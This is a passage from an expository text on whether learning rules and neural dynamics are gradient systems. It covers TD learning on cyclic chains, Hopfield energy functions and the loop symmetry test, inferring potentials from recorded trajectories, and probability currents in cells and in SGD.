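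The rule still converges, because the eigenvalues of B, 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i, all have positive real parts. An error shared by all three states shrinks slowly, by a factor of about 2.7 in 30 units of time. Differences between the states' errors rotate around the cycle as they shrink. One full turn takes about 24 units of time, and the differences shrink by a factor of roughly 120,000 over that turn, so a plot of the estimates would not show the rotation.

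Half the summed squared error, ½|e|², is a strict Lyapunov function. It changes at the rate −(|e|² − 0.9e·Pe)/3. Because P only permutes the errors, e·Pe is at most |e|², so the rate is never above −|e|²/30. A metric that makes the rule a gradient therefore exists everywhere except at the true values. The velocity points along −(e − 0.9Pe), and subtracting a vector 0.9 times as long as e can turn e by at most 64 degrees, so the metric is only moderately distorted and its condition number need never exceed 19. For a general discount factor γ, the bound is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 199 at γ = 0.99. At the true values, no continuous metric works because the eigenvalues are non-real, so TD learning on this cycle is not a gradient system in any neighbourhood of its solution.

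If the learner instead moves from each state to either of the others with probability ½, the chain is reversible and B is symmetric. Its eigenvalues are 0.033, 0.483 and 0.483, the same as before but without the imaginary parts. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves the general result and identifies the potential. This is half the weighted sum of the mean squared error, with weight 1 − γ, and a measure of how much the error differs between neighbouring states, with weight γ. Showing the contrast takes at least three states, because with two states every move one way needs a move back, so the chain is always reversible.

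The rotation is harmless when a table stores a separate estimate for each state, but it can matter when a neural network or other formula supplies the estimates. The formula restricts which combinations of errors can change, and the rotation can dominate the changes that remain. In 1997, John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy built a three-state example in which the estimates spiral outward forever. Brandfonbrener and Bruna note that the estimates converge to a local optimum with the same formula if the chain is reversible.

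They also give a condition under which the estimates converge to the true values without full reversibility. At every parameter setting, the condition number that measures how unevenly the formula responds in different directions must be smaller than a reversibility coefficient, which is computed from the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of B. This coefficient is about 7.9 for the one-way cycle with γ = 0.9 and infinite for a reversible chain.

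Another remedy in the same paper is to wait k steps before relying on an estimate, which replaces 0.9P with (0.9P)ᵏ. On the three-state cycle, three steps lead back to the starting state, so P³ is the identity. With k = 3, the update becomes e' = −0.09e, which is gradient descent on the squared error.

### The two-weight rule, above and below its boundary

The theorem also applies to curl descent, the sign-flipped rule w₁' = w₂(s − w₁w₂), w₂' = −w₁(s − w₁w₂) of Ninou and colleagues. When w₁² + w₂² < 2s, the weights circle forever, so no metric makes the rule a gradient in that region.

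Above the boundary, the loss itself is no help in finding a metric, since it rises wherever |w₁| > |w₂|. But another function falls:

V = (w₁⁴ − w₂⁴)/((w₁² + w₂²)² − 4s·w₁w₂).

The rule keeps R = w₁² + w₂² constant, and V changes at the rate −4R³(s − w₁w₂)²/(R² − 4s·w₁w₂)². When R exceeds 2s, the denominator is never zero, so this rate is negative except at solutions. Some metric therefore makes the rule a gradient system everywhere in this region except at the solutions, where the rule is at rest. With s = 1 and a start at (2, −1), V falls steadily from 0.45 to −1.09, even while the loss is rising.

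So the rule has an objective in this region, but not the intended one. No metric can make the rule gradient descent on the loss at states where the loss is rising.

No continuous function falls along every path on the boundary circle, even though every path converges. The circle has two rest points, and every path on it moves clockwise until it reaches one of them. Paths on one half of the circle run from the first rest point to the second, and paths on the other half run from the second back to the first. A continuous function that fell along all of them would have to be lower at each rest point than at the other, which is impossible.

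### What a fitted metric explains

Shoji and colleagues take their results to support the view that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. Two other papers support a similar view. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes both machine learning and natural selection as a force, usually the gradient of performance, multiplied by a metric, plus a bias term that covers momentum and similar effects. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives Khan and Rue's "Bayesian learning rule" from a single natural-gradient update. That rule covers methods from stochastic gradient descent to Newton's method and the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity.

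Surace and colleagues had already raised the main objection in 2018, which is that a gradient model predicts very little if the metric is free, because so many fields are gradients under some metric. A metric for n quantities consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions of the state. For a network with 1,010 weights, that is 510,555 functions to explain a learning rule with only 1,010 components. The theorem strengthens the objection because it shows that, away from rest points, a rule is natural gradient descent on V under some metric if and only if it lowers V. Once we know that the rule lowers V, knowing that such a metric exists adds no information about the rule.

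Finding a metric that makes a rule a gradient does not identify a unique objective either. Mangesius and Delvenne's symmetric networks have many potentials besides the two already mentioned. Any smooth, strictly convex function of a node's value, summed over the nodes, gives an objective for which the same motion is gradient descent, and each objective has its own metric. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) interprets one rule for adjusting a set of probabilities both as noisy gradient descent in the ordinary metric and as a noisy, discrete form of natural gradient descent.

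The objection is much weaker against a metric chosen in advance. The Shahshahani metric depends only on the shares and is the same for every payoff matrix, so a population can fail the test, and many do. Surace and colleagues suggest several ways to choose a metric in advance in neuroscience. The metric could count changes as equally long if they use the same amount of a cell's energy, or if they have the same relative size, or it could treat all neurons of one type alike. They are cautious about the Fisher metric, because its mathematical appeal is no reason to expect that evolution favoured it.

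The choice of metric affects what a model predicts. Two models of how a neuron adjusts its own response, from 2007 and 2013, used the same cost but predicted different paths because one used the ordinary metric and the other used the Fisher metric. For changes in the strength and reliability of a synapse, the available data fit the ordinary metric after normalization, but Surace and colleagues doubt that the data are sufficient to exclude a metric based on energy cost.

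A fitted metric can still be a useful measurement, because its smallest condition number shows how far a rule departs from ordinary steepest descent on a stated loss. For TD learning on the cycle, that number is 19. But the universal claim is too strong, since TD learning on the cycle is effective by any reasonable standard and is not a gradient system around its solution. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* also derives non-gradient rules as the best available ones when an outside force pushes on the parameters and makes some directions harder to travel than others.

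## Checking whether a network has an energy function

Any rule that lowers some function is a gradient system away from its rest points, but there is no general recipe for finding the function. In a network of simple units, we can often construct it from the connection weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the state is the list of the units' activities. Researchers call this function an energy, a term borrowed from physics.

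### Symmetric weights, one unit at a time

*Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) proposed a network that works as a memory. Given a partial or damaged pattern, it should move to the nearest stored one. Each unit i has an activity sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 (Hopfield used 1 and 0, which makes the algebra slightly longer). The weight wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and no unit connects to itself. At random moments, a unit adds up its input, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, and sets sᵢ to the sign of hᵢ. If hᵢ is zero, sᵢ stays the same.

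The energy is E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, summed over all ordered pairs. It is low when units with a positive connection agree and units with a negative connection disagree. The proof that the energy falls has four steps.

1. Suppose unit i changes by Δsᵢ, which is +2 or −2, while the others stay fixed. Only the terms that contain sᵢ change, so ΔE = −½Δsᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ)sⱼ.
2. If the weights are symmetric, wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ and the sum is 2hᵢ. Then ΔE = −Δsᵢhᵢ.
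3. A unit changes only to match the sign of its input, so Δsᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and ΔE = −2|hᵢ|, which is negative.
4. The network has finitely many states, so the energy cannot keep falling. The changes stop at a state where every unit agrees with its input.

The argument does not depend on the order of the updates. If each unit compares its input with a threshold, E gains one term per unit and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

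Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, extended the proof to units whose output varies smoothly. Without the electrical constants and outside inputs, the equations are uᵢ' = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼVⱼ, where uᵢ is the internal state of a unit and Vᵢ = g(uᵢ) is its output, for a rising S-shaped curve g. The energy is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ + Σ ∫₀^Vᵢ g⁻¹(v) dv.

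With symmetric weights, the slope of E in the direction of Vᵢ is uᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼVⱼ, which equals −uᵢ'. The output changes at the rate Vᵢ' = kᵢuᵢ', where kᵢ is the slope of g at uᵢ. E therefore changes at the rate −Σ kᵢ(uᵢ')², which is negative until the network stops changing. These formulas also give Vᵢ' = −kᵢ ∂E/∂Vᵢ, so the outputs follow steepest descent under a metric that divides each squared step by kᵢ. This is why Hopfield's contour map for two units shows paths that cross the contours at angles other than 90 degrees.

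Cohen and Grossberg (1983) had already found an energy for a broader family,

xᵢ' = aᵢ(xᵢ)[bᵢ(xᵢ) − Σₖ cᵢₖdₖ(xₖ)],

in which the cᵢₖ are symmetric, the aᵢ are positive and the dₖ never decrease. The family includes models of competing species as well as neural networks. Their interest was in networks whose weights change slowly through learning or development. Since the proof works for any symmetric weights, slow changes that preserve the symmetry cannot make such a network start to oscillate.

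### Updating several units at once

The first step of the discrete proof assumes that the other units stay fixed while one updates. Take two units with a weight of +1 in each direction, starting at (+1, −1). If one unit updates first, it takes the other's sign and the network stops changing, with E = −1. If both update together, they keep swapping signs, alternating between (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and E stays at +1.

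Symmetric networks with simultaneous updates have no cycles longer than two states. *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990) proves that simultaneous updating is a special case of updating one unit at a time. If two copies of a network each receive input only from the other and are updated alternately, one copy goes through the even-numbered states of the original network and the other goes through the odd-numbered ones. Units within a copy are not connected to each other, so updating them together has the same effect as updating them in turn. The doubled network also has symmetric weights, so it eventually stops changing. The original network must then stop or alternate between two states, at least if no input is ever exactly zero. *Dynamical Stability of Threshold Networks over Undirected Signed Graphs* (2023) reaches the same conclusion using an energy function for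 simultaneous updates.

Mixed schedules can produce very long cycles. *On Symmetry versus Asynchronism* (2021) studies symmetric networks in which each unit updates at set steps of a repeating three-step schedule. In some of these networks, the cycle length grows faster than any power of the number of units. By the argument above, such a cycle can occur only if some connected units update at the same time.

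A symmetric network can also be slow to settle. Goles and Martinez construct one with five units that takes nine steps to reach a fixed point when all units update simultaneously. Three of the units only make the other two repeat their earlier path. Each repetition of the construction adds three units and roughly doubles the length of the path, so a large network may have an energy function and still not settle in any practical time.

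### The smallest network without an energy

Now let the two weights have opposite signs, w₁₂ = 1 and w₂₁ = −1. Unit 1 takes the sign of unit 2, and unit 2 takes the opposite sign to unit 1. From (+1, +1), unit 2 changes and the state is (+1, −1). Unit 1 then changes, giving (−1, −1). Unit 2 changes again, giving (−1, +1), and then unit 1 changes, which returns the network to (+1, +1).

In each of the four states, exactly one unit disagrees with its input, so the cycle is the same whether the units update together or in turn. Because the states repeat, no function of the state can fall at every change. Hopfield's formula gives E = 0 in all four states because the two weights cancel. This is matching pennies again, with unit 1 as Even and unit 2 as Odd. *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* lists the general result that, under simultaneous updates, a network with antisymmetric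 weights ends in a cycle of length four.

### Rescaling and the loop test

A network can have an energy function even if its weights are asymmetric. If w₁₂ = 2 and w₂₁ = 1, each unit updates to match the other's sign. Halving w₁₂ makes the weights symmetric without changing any update, so −s₁s₂ is an energy function for the original network too.

The same idea works in larger networks if there are positive numbers dᵢ with dᵢwᵢⱼ = dⱼwⱼᵢ for every pair. The energy is then −½ Σ dᵢwᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, and it changes by −2dᵢ|hᵢ| when unit i changes. With graded units, the dᵢ become part of the metric. Suitable numbers exist exactly when the weights meet two conditions:

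- wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ have the same sign, or are both zero;
- around every loop of three or more units, the product of the weights is the same in both directions.

Shih and Weng (2000), in *Cycle-symmetric matrices and convergent neural networks*, credit this equivalence to Parter and Youngs (1962). In 1998, Fiedler and Gedeon used the two conditions to extend Cohen and Grossberg's theorem. Shih and Weng show that rescaling the variables reduces the extended theorem to the original.

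One can check this without listing the loops. Starting from d₁ = 1, one follows the connections, using dⱼ = dᵢwᵢⱼ/wⱼᵢ to give each new unit a value, and then checks that the remaining connections satisfy the same equation. Matching signs keep the values positive, and equal loop products ensure that two routes to the same unit give the same value. A Markov chain is reversible under the same condition, with jump probabilities as the weights and the long-run probabilities of the states as the dᵢ.

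A ring of three units shows why the loops matter. Each unit receives a weight of 2 from the unit before it and a weight of 1 from the unit after it. Every pair, taken alone, is the harmless example with weights 2 and 1. But the product of the weights is 8 in one direction around the ring and 1 in the other, so no rescaling can make them symmetric. Each unit takes the sign of the one before it, because the weight from that unit is larger. Under simultaneous updates, a single +1 travels around the ring forever. One-at-a-time updates can also cycle. Starting from (+1, −1, −1), updating the units repeatedly in the order 2, 1, 3 returns the network to its start after six changes. If the order is random, however, each change has an even chance of making all three units agree, which stops the network, so it almost always comes to rest even though it has no energy function.

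For sign units, passing the test guarantees an energy under one-at-a-time updates, but failing it does not rule one out. Let w₁₂ = 2, w₂₁ = 1, w₂₃ = 3, w₃₂ = 1, w₁₃ = 6 and w₃₁ = 1. Both loop products are 6, and d = (1, 2, 6) satisfies dᵢwᵢⱼ = dⱼwⱼᵢ for every pair. If w₁₃ is 5 instead, the products are 6 and 5, so the network fails the test. Unit 1 still takes the sign of unit 3, so both networks make identical moves and the first network's energy also falls in the second.

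It is tempting to treat a network that nearly passes as safe. Hopfield took the pragmatic view in 1984 that approximate symmetry will suffice, whereas Cohen and Grossberg give a counterexample, a model of three competing species:

x₁' = x₁(1 − x₁ − αx₂ − βx₃), x₂' = x₂(1 − βx₁ − x₂ − αx₃), x₃' = x₃(1 − αx₁ − βx₂ − x₃).

If α < 1 < β and α + β > 2, almost all positive starting populations oscillate forever. The values α = 0.99 and β = 1.02 meet these conditions, even though they make the matrix very nearly symmetric. The loop products are α³ and β³, or about 0.970 and 1.061. When α and β both equal 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1 is a rest point, so the energy is flat across a triangle and even the slightest asymmetry determines the motion. A memory network with well-separated minima is much less sensitive to asymmetry. Approximate symmetry is probably good enough there, but the asymmetry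 has to be compared with the steepness of the energy, not just with the size of the weights.

### Asymmetry in large random networks

Hopfield also ran his 1982 network with random weights between −1 and 1, drawn separately for the two directions of each connection. With 30 units it usually settled quickly, and 50 trials with one set of weights all ended in one of the same two or three ways. Occasionally it entered a short cycle. It could also wander irregularly among about 25 states close to one particular state, out of roughly a billion possible states. Hopfield explained this stability with the formula in step 1. Half of the change in energy is −½Δsᵢhᵢ, which is always negative. The other half involves the reverse weights and is as likely to be positive as negative, so it acts like noise added to a downhill motion.

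In larger networks, asymmetry can have much stronger effects. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, analysed graded units with random asymmetric weights. In the standard form of their model,

xᵢ' = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ),

where each Jᵢⱼ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance g²/N. About half of all pairs therefore have weights of opposite sign, and the network fails the first condition of the loop test everywhere. As N grows without limit, activity dies out if g is below 1 and is chaotic if g is above 1. The threshold is where silence becomes unstable. The eigenvalues of the weight matrix fill a disc of radius g, the leak term −xᵢ shifts them left by 1, and the rightmost one reaches zero at g = 1. With symmetric weights the same units would come to rest at any g.

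The value 1 is specific to this response curve. *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) reports that large networks with sufficiently sharp curves are chaotic at every gain. Hopfield's units had the sharpest curve possible, so the stable behavior he found may be partly due to the small size of his networks, though his networks also differed from these equations by updating units one at a time in random order.

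In a chaotic system, nearby states separate exponentially. The rates of separation in different directions are called Lyapunov exponents, and a system with N units has N of them. Sompolinsky and colleagues calculated the largest and left the full set as an open problem. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, solved it for the limit of large N, starting from a derivation by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The number of expanding directions grows in proportion to N, so the chaos involves the whole network rather than a few unstable units. The activity still ends up in a small part of the state space. Earlier simulations cited by Clark put the dimension of that region below about a tenth of N, even for large g.

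### Memories that move

Asymmetry can be useful when a network has to produce a sequence. Hopfield's rule stores a pattern ξ, with entries ±1, by adding ξᵢξⱼ to each weight wᵢⱼ. This term is symmetric and makes the pattern an energy minimum. Hopfield then added an asymmetric term that pushes the network from each pattern to the next. After careful adjustment, the network stayed near one pattern for a while and then moved on, but he could not get sequences of more than four patterns.

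In *Critical Dynamics and Cyclic Memory Retrieval in Non-reciprocal Hopfield Networks*, Xue, Maghrebi and colleagues (2025) work out the case of two patterns. The units form two groups, one where the patterns agree and one where they differ. Connections within a group are symmetric, with strength λ₊. Connections between the groups have strength λ₋ and opposite signs in the two directions, as in the two-unit network without an energy. Without noise, a group keeps its sign as long as the input from its own units outweighs the input from the other group. The memories are therefore stable when λ₊ exceeds λ₋, even though the weights fail the loop test, and the network cycles through them when λ₋ is larger.

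Noise shifts the boundary. Let β be the inverse of the noise level. Memories fade if βλ₊ is below 1. When βλ₊ is just above 1, the cycle begins once βλ₋ exceeds (βλ₊ − 1)/3, and it is very slow near this boundary. For βλ₊ = 1.06, the formula of Xue and colleagues gives a period of about 180 time units at βλ₋ = 0.04 and about 2,200 at 0.0202, just above the boundary of 0.02. Someone looking at a short recording could therefore easily mistake the cycle for a stable memory.

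Aguilera and De Martino (2026), in *Storing Infinite Dynamical Attractors in Nonreciprocal Associative Neural Networks*, study how many moving memories a network can hold. They link patterns in pairs and assign each pair a rotation angle, where zero gives ordinary static memories. If all the angles are zero, the network can hold about 0.138 patterns per unit, the classical limit. If all pairs share an angle large enough to produce cycles, the capacity drops far below this. If the angles are spread evenly around the circle, the capacity rises to about 0.27 for a static memory among rotating ones, and it also rises for most cyclic memories, probably because memories with different rhythms interfere less. Simulations with 500,000 units support the theory. The network cannot retrieve a cycle with an angle above about 58 degrees, however few others it stores.

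Kumar, Khina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Points*, build networks from one-way rings. Each position in a ring is a block of units, and each block takes the majority sign of the block before it, so a pattern of signs travels around the ring. Rings of lengths 3, 4 and 5 together repeat only after 60 steps. With n units, the construction has at least exp(c₁n/(log n)²) different cycles, each at least exp(c₂√n/log n) steps long, for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. In large networks, a cycle recovers even after random errors in nearly half of the units. The proof requires simultaneous updates, and it is not known whether anything similar holds when units update one at a time.

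Networks of this kind can still have a landscape in a statistical sense. *Quantification of motor network dynamics in Parkinson's disease* explains that one adds noise, finds the long-run probability P of each state, and defines U = −ln P. Yan and co-authors applied this approach to general neural networks in 2013. Fully describing the dynamics also requires a flux, a steady current of probability that *Non-equilibrium landscape and flux reveal the stability-flexibility-energy tradeoff in working memory* derives from the same noisy equations. For a network that cycles, U typically has a ring-shaped valley, and the flux carries the state around it. But U exists for any noisy network with a long-run distribution, whatever its wiring, and a low value means only that the network visits a state often, so U is much weaker evidence of an objective than a Hopfield energy.

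### Energy and purpose

A network with a Hopfield energy will eventually stop changing, and it can rest only in states where no change to a single unit would lower the energy. This doesn't show that any unit responds to the energy. Each unit uses only its own input, and the review *Metastable dynamics of neural circuits and networks* describes the energy as a global quantity that no individual neuron has access to.

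Having an energy function is also weak evidence of what a network is for, because networks with random symmetric weights have one too. Even in a network designed as a memory, the energy minima are not the same set as the intended memories. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and started it from random states. The energy fell in every trial, but while about 85% of trials ended in an assigned memory, 5% ended very near one and 10% in stable states with no obvious meaning.

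He then stored 500 patterns in 100 units, far beyond capacity. None of the patterns was stable any longer, though the proof that energy falls still applied. Even so, units changed faster at first when the starting state was unfamiliar, and this difference was usually enough to tell a stored pattern from a new one. The energy minima alone would not reveal it.

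## Inferring a hidden potential from recorded behaviour

Outside observers often have only a record of the states a system passed through, without its equations or connection weights. Whether they can infer a potential from that record depends mainly on how often the system revisits the same regions of state space.

### One path fits too easily

A single smooth path that never crosses itself or stops on the way always fits some potential exactly, even in the ordinary metric. One such potential V equals minus the work done so far at each point of the path, and is constant in the directions perpendicular to the path, within a tube thin enough not to overlap itself. The slope of V is minus the speed along the path and zero across it, so −∇V equals the velocity at every point of the path. A perfect fit to one such path is therefore no evidence about the system.

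For the rotation x' = −y, y' = x, minus the angle is a potential that fits perfectly over the first 350 degrees of the unit circle. By then it has fallen by 6.1, and to return to its starting value it would have to climb across a gap only 0.17 wide, with an average slope of about 35. No observed speed exceeds 1. An observer can reject this potential before the loop closes, but the rejection depends on assuming that the potential is nowhere much steeper than the recorded speeds.

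Data are better when they include repeated visits to the same region. The system may return by itself, the observer may start it from many different states, or noise can repeatedly push it away from its resting place. Without noise, the spiral x' = −x − y, y' = x − y soon settles, and most of a long record shows it at rest.

### Fitting a vector field

The most direct procedure is to estimate the velocity at many states, fit a formula f to the estimates, and apply the Jacobian symmetry test to f. For a linear system, fitting f means regressing each small displacement on the current state. If independent noise adds a variance of 2 per unit of time to each coordinate of the spiral, the estimated difference between the off-diagonal entries has a standard error of about 2/√T after T units of time. The true entries are −1 and 1, so their difference of 2 is about four standard errors from zero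 when T = 16.

Entries (i, j) and (j, i) of the estimated Jacobian are never exactly equal, so it helps to fit a second model of the form −∇V and compare how well the two models predict new data. The observations must also be close together in time. Over a long interval, the effect of a small change in the starting state is given by a product of symmetric matrices, which is generally not symmetric, so a true gradient system can fail the test.

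If f passes the test under a metric chosen in advance, integration gives the potential. Surace and colleagues note that this potential is unique up to a constant within the basin of attraction of a single equilibrium. If the metric is free, a longer recording may not determine the potential, as Mangesius and Delvenne showed with symmetric networks.

### Counting moves in both directions

When a noisy system is in a steady state, meaning the probability of each state no longer changes, an observer can count moves instead of estimating velocities. The net current from state i to state j is the share of all steps that go from i to j minus the share that go from j to i. Detailed balance means that every net current is zero. For a Markov chain, this is the same reversibility condition that determined whether temporal-difference learning was a gradient.

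Suppose a system with three states in a ring moves clockwise with probability 0.5 at each step, moves counterclockwise with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays put. It spends a third of its time in each state, so clockwise moves across any one edge make up 0.167 of all steps and counterclockwise moves 0.067. The difference is a net clockwise current of 0.1 per edge. A system that moves in each direction with probability 0.35 also spends a third of its time in each state, but has no net current. *Probability currents as principal characteristics in the statistical mechanics* therefore proposes describing a steady state by its currents as well as its distribution.

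The loop criterion leads to the same conclusion from the move probabilities. Their product is 0.125 clockwise around the ring and 0.008 counterclockwise. *Markov generators as non-hermitian supersymmetric quantum Hamiltonians* (2024) expresses the criterion as a discrete version of the gradient test. If each state had a height, and the logarithm of the forward-to-backward probability ratio on each edge equalled the drop in height, the logarithms would sum to zero around the loop. Here they sum to 3 ln 2.5, or about 2.75.

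Entropy production measures how easily one can tell a record from the same record played backward. It is the sum, over all pairs of states, of the current times the logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward moves. For the ring, this is 3 × 0.1 × ln 2.5, or about 0.27 nats per step, where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

*Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (2017) describes a test that uses this quantity as accumulating evidence for "forward" against "backward". In the ring, each clockwise move multiplies the odds by 2.5 and each counterclockwise move divides them by 2.5. A lead of five clockwise moves gives odds of about 98 to 1, and the chain takes 17 steps on average to reach that lead.

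An observer who does not know the probabilities needs more data. In 100 steps, clockwise moves outnumber backward ones by 30 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8, so the average lead is nearly four standard deviations above zero. A typical record has 50 moves one way and 20 the other. Seventy tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about once in 2,300 tries. Counts make a better test than estimated entropy production, because the estimate is never negative and random variation can make it positive even when the true value is zero. For example, the balanced chain, with probability 0.35 each way, produces no entropy, but 100 steps of it give an estimate of roughly 0.02 nats per step.

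Suppose a continuous state x near a fixed point follows x' = Ax plus noise with covariance 2D per unit of time. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* gives the condition for zero current as AD = DAᵀ. If the noise is independent and equally strong in all directions, D is a multiple of the identity and the condition reduces to the symmetry test, A = Aᵀ.

In general, the condition holds exactly when A = −DU for some symmetric matrix U. The average motion is then steepest descent on ½x·Ux under the metric D⁻¹, so the noise determines a metric that the average motion alone does not. The condition can fail even when A is symmetric, so a system can carry currents although its average motion is an ordinary gradient.

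### Fitting a function that falls

An observer can also search directly for a strict Lyapunov function. The observer writes V as a weighted sum of simple functions, V = Σ wₖφₖ, and requires every recorded step to lower V. These conditions are linear in the weights, so a linear program can either find suitable weights or prove that none exist. If none exist, Gordan's theorem (1873) guarantees that some of the recorded steps can be combined, with positive multipliers, so that the changes in each φₖ sum to zero. When each φₖ is 1 in one state and 0 in all others, such a combination consists of closed loops, like the four moves of matching pennies.

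If no function in a family decreases at every step of the recorded path, that rules out only the functions in that family. Suppose one records the rotation every quarter turn, starting at (1, 0). Any combination of x², xy and y² has the same value at (−1, 0) as at (1, 0), so half a turn rules out this whole family, even though V = x falls throughout that half turn. Ruling out every function takes a full turn, because only then does the system return to its starting point.

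A successful fit shows only that V falls over the recorded steps. A natural next test is to start new runs where the fitted V should barely fall and check whether it still does. In a noisy system, V can rise on a single step by chance, so the test has to use the average change in V over steps that start in each region.

### Currents in living cells

Battle, Broedersz and colleagues (2016), in *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems*, developed a way to find currents in videos of cells. They first tried it on an isolated flagellum, the whip-like appendage of the alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, whose regular beat traces an obvious loop in a space of shapes. They then turned to a harder case, the primary cilium, a hair-like protrusion of kidney cells that seems to move at random. They described each cilium by its angle and curvature, divided the plane of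 these quantities into boxes, and found that the numbers of crossings between neighbouring boxes in each direction did not balance. *Researchers find that the equilibrium of living cells is unsteady* (2016), from the Dutch research funder NWO-I, describes the seemingly random motion as cyclical. The imbalance rules out a passive rod that thermal noise jostles in an elastic potential.

*Time Irreversibility and Criticality in the Motility of a Flagellate Microorganism* (Wan and Goldstein, 2018) describes a natural counterpart to the three-state ring, an alga with eight flagella that switches between forward runs, long stops and sudden "shocks" in which the beat reverses. The switches form net cycles, from which Wan and Goldstein calculated an entropy production.

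Unequal counts of forward and backward moves between states are evidence of circulation only in a steady state. If a population moves once from state A to state B, forward moves outnumber backward ones even though there is no loop. *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (2020) guards against this by checking that the probability of each brain state stays nearly constant, which means the flows into and out of each state cancel.

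*Inferring cell state by quantitative motility analysis reveals a dynamic state system* compares how different cells crawl. A test for unequal transitions detected an imbalance in muscle stem cells as they activated, but not in fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) or myoblasts (immature muscle cells). The imbalance disappeared when the time windows overlapped so much that the first and last were only 13 minutes apart. Activation is a one-way change, so the imbalance may come from cells progressing through it rather than circulating among states.

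### The late phase of stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. Its average update is a gradient, so it passes the symmetry test. But the weights keep moving after the loss has levelled off, and the noise that moves them is much stronger in some directions than in others.

Near a minimum, the average motion is −Hx, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The condition for zero current then becomes HD = DH. Itin (2026), in *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, proves a version of this for a simplified model of SGD. The model is reversible if and only if its curvature and noise matrices commute once suitably transformed.

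A two-weight example shows how the current arises. Let the loss be ½(x² + 3y²), and let D have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). In the steady state, x has variance 1, y has variance 1/3, and their covariance is 1/4. The average motion pulls the weights inward and diffusion spreads them outward, but the two do not cancel. What remains is a flow of probability with velocity

((−3x + 12y)/13, (−4x + 3y)/13).

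This flow runs clockwise around ellipses, takes about 13 units of time per turn, and produces a third of a nat of entropy per unit of time. Each weight's position loses most of its correlation with earlier positions within about one unit of time, so a plot of the path would look like random jitter. Without the noise, every path would descend the loss.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, argued that deep networks behave this way. They defined an effective potential from the steady-state probabilities, like the U = −ln P of noisy networks, and showed that it equals the loss only if the noise is the same in all directions. In the networks they measured, the rank of the noise covariance was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. They concluded that the most likely paths are closed loops. However, uneven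 noise alone does not imply a current. If D in the example were diagonal with entries 1 and 2, it would commute with H, so nothing would circulate even though the effective potential would still differ from the loss.

To look for loops, Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on 7 × 7-pixel images of handwritten digits for 100,000 epochs (passes through the data) and discarded the first 1,000. A Fourier analysis of the weight changes showed slow components that pure noise would not produce, and the weights remained correlated over very long lags.

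This is weak evidence for circulation. In a steady state, the spectrum and autocorrelation of a single weight are the same whether the record runs forward or backward, so they cannot reveal a current. Testing whether one weight tends to lead another could have revealed one. The gradient over the whole dataset also shrank by a factor of about 3 during the run, which suggests that the slow components may come from continuing drift.

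In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photographs and tracked its weights along the first and thirtieth most strongly curved directions of the loss. The curvatures differed by a factor of about 6, but the weights spread about equally far in both directions. Noise proportional to the curvature would have this effect, because D⁻¹H would then be a multiple of the identity and the effective potential would curve equally in every direction.

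When Kunin and colleagues plotted position against velocity in each direction, they saw noisy clockwise rotation. They dispute the claim that SGD converges to limit cycles, because rotations at many unrelated rates combine into a path that never closes.

That rotation comes from momentum, a simpler source than a missing potential. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next, so the weights in this training run behave like a heavy ball rolling in a bowl with friction. Kunin and colleagues assume that the noise and the curvature commute, which leaves no current among the weights alone. Currents appear only when the state includes velocity.

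Those currents are not evidence of irreversibility either. *Identification and quantification of irreversibility in stochastic systems* explains that a time-reversal test must distinguish variables that keep their sign when time runs backward, such as positions, from those that change it, such as velocities. When the signs of the velocities are reversed, the modelled steady state has the same statistics in both directions of time.

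Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, find a kind of irreversibility that needs no rotation. One step of gradient descent followed by one step in reverse does not lead back to the start. To a first approximation, steps of size η follow the gradient of L + (η/4)|∇L|² instead of the gradient of the loss L. With a finite dataset, an SGD step can reach only finitely many points, and the exact reverse step often has probability zero. The usual formula for entropy production then diverges, so they add a small artificial noise and study the limit as it vanishes.

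Itin directly measured time asymmetry in image-recognition networks. The method multiplies changes in curvature by the displacement between two successive states, giving a quantity that changes sign when the states are swapped. A nonzero average therefore shows that the two directions of time differ. The networks showed an asymmetry, but they may not have reached a steady state during the finite measurement windows, so the asymmetry could reflect drift or step size rather than circulation.

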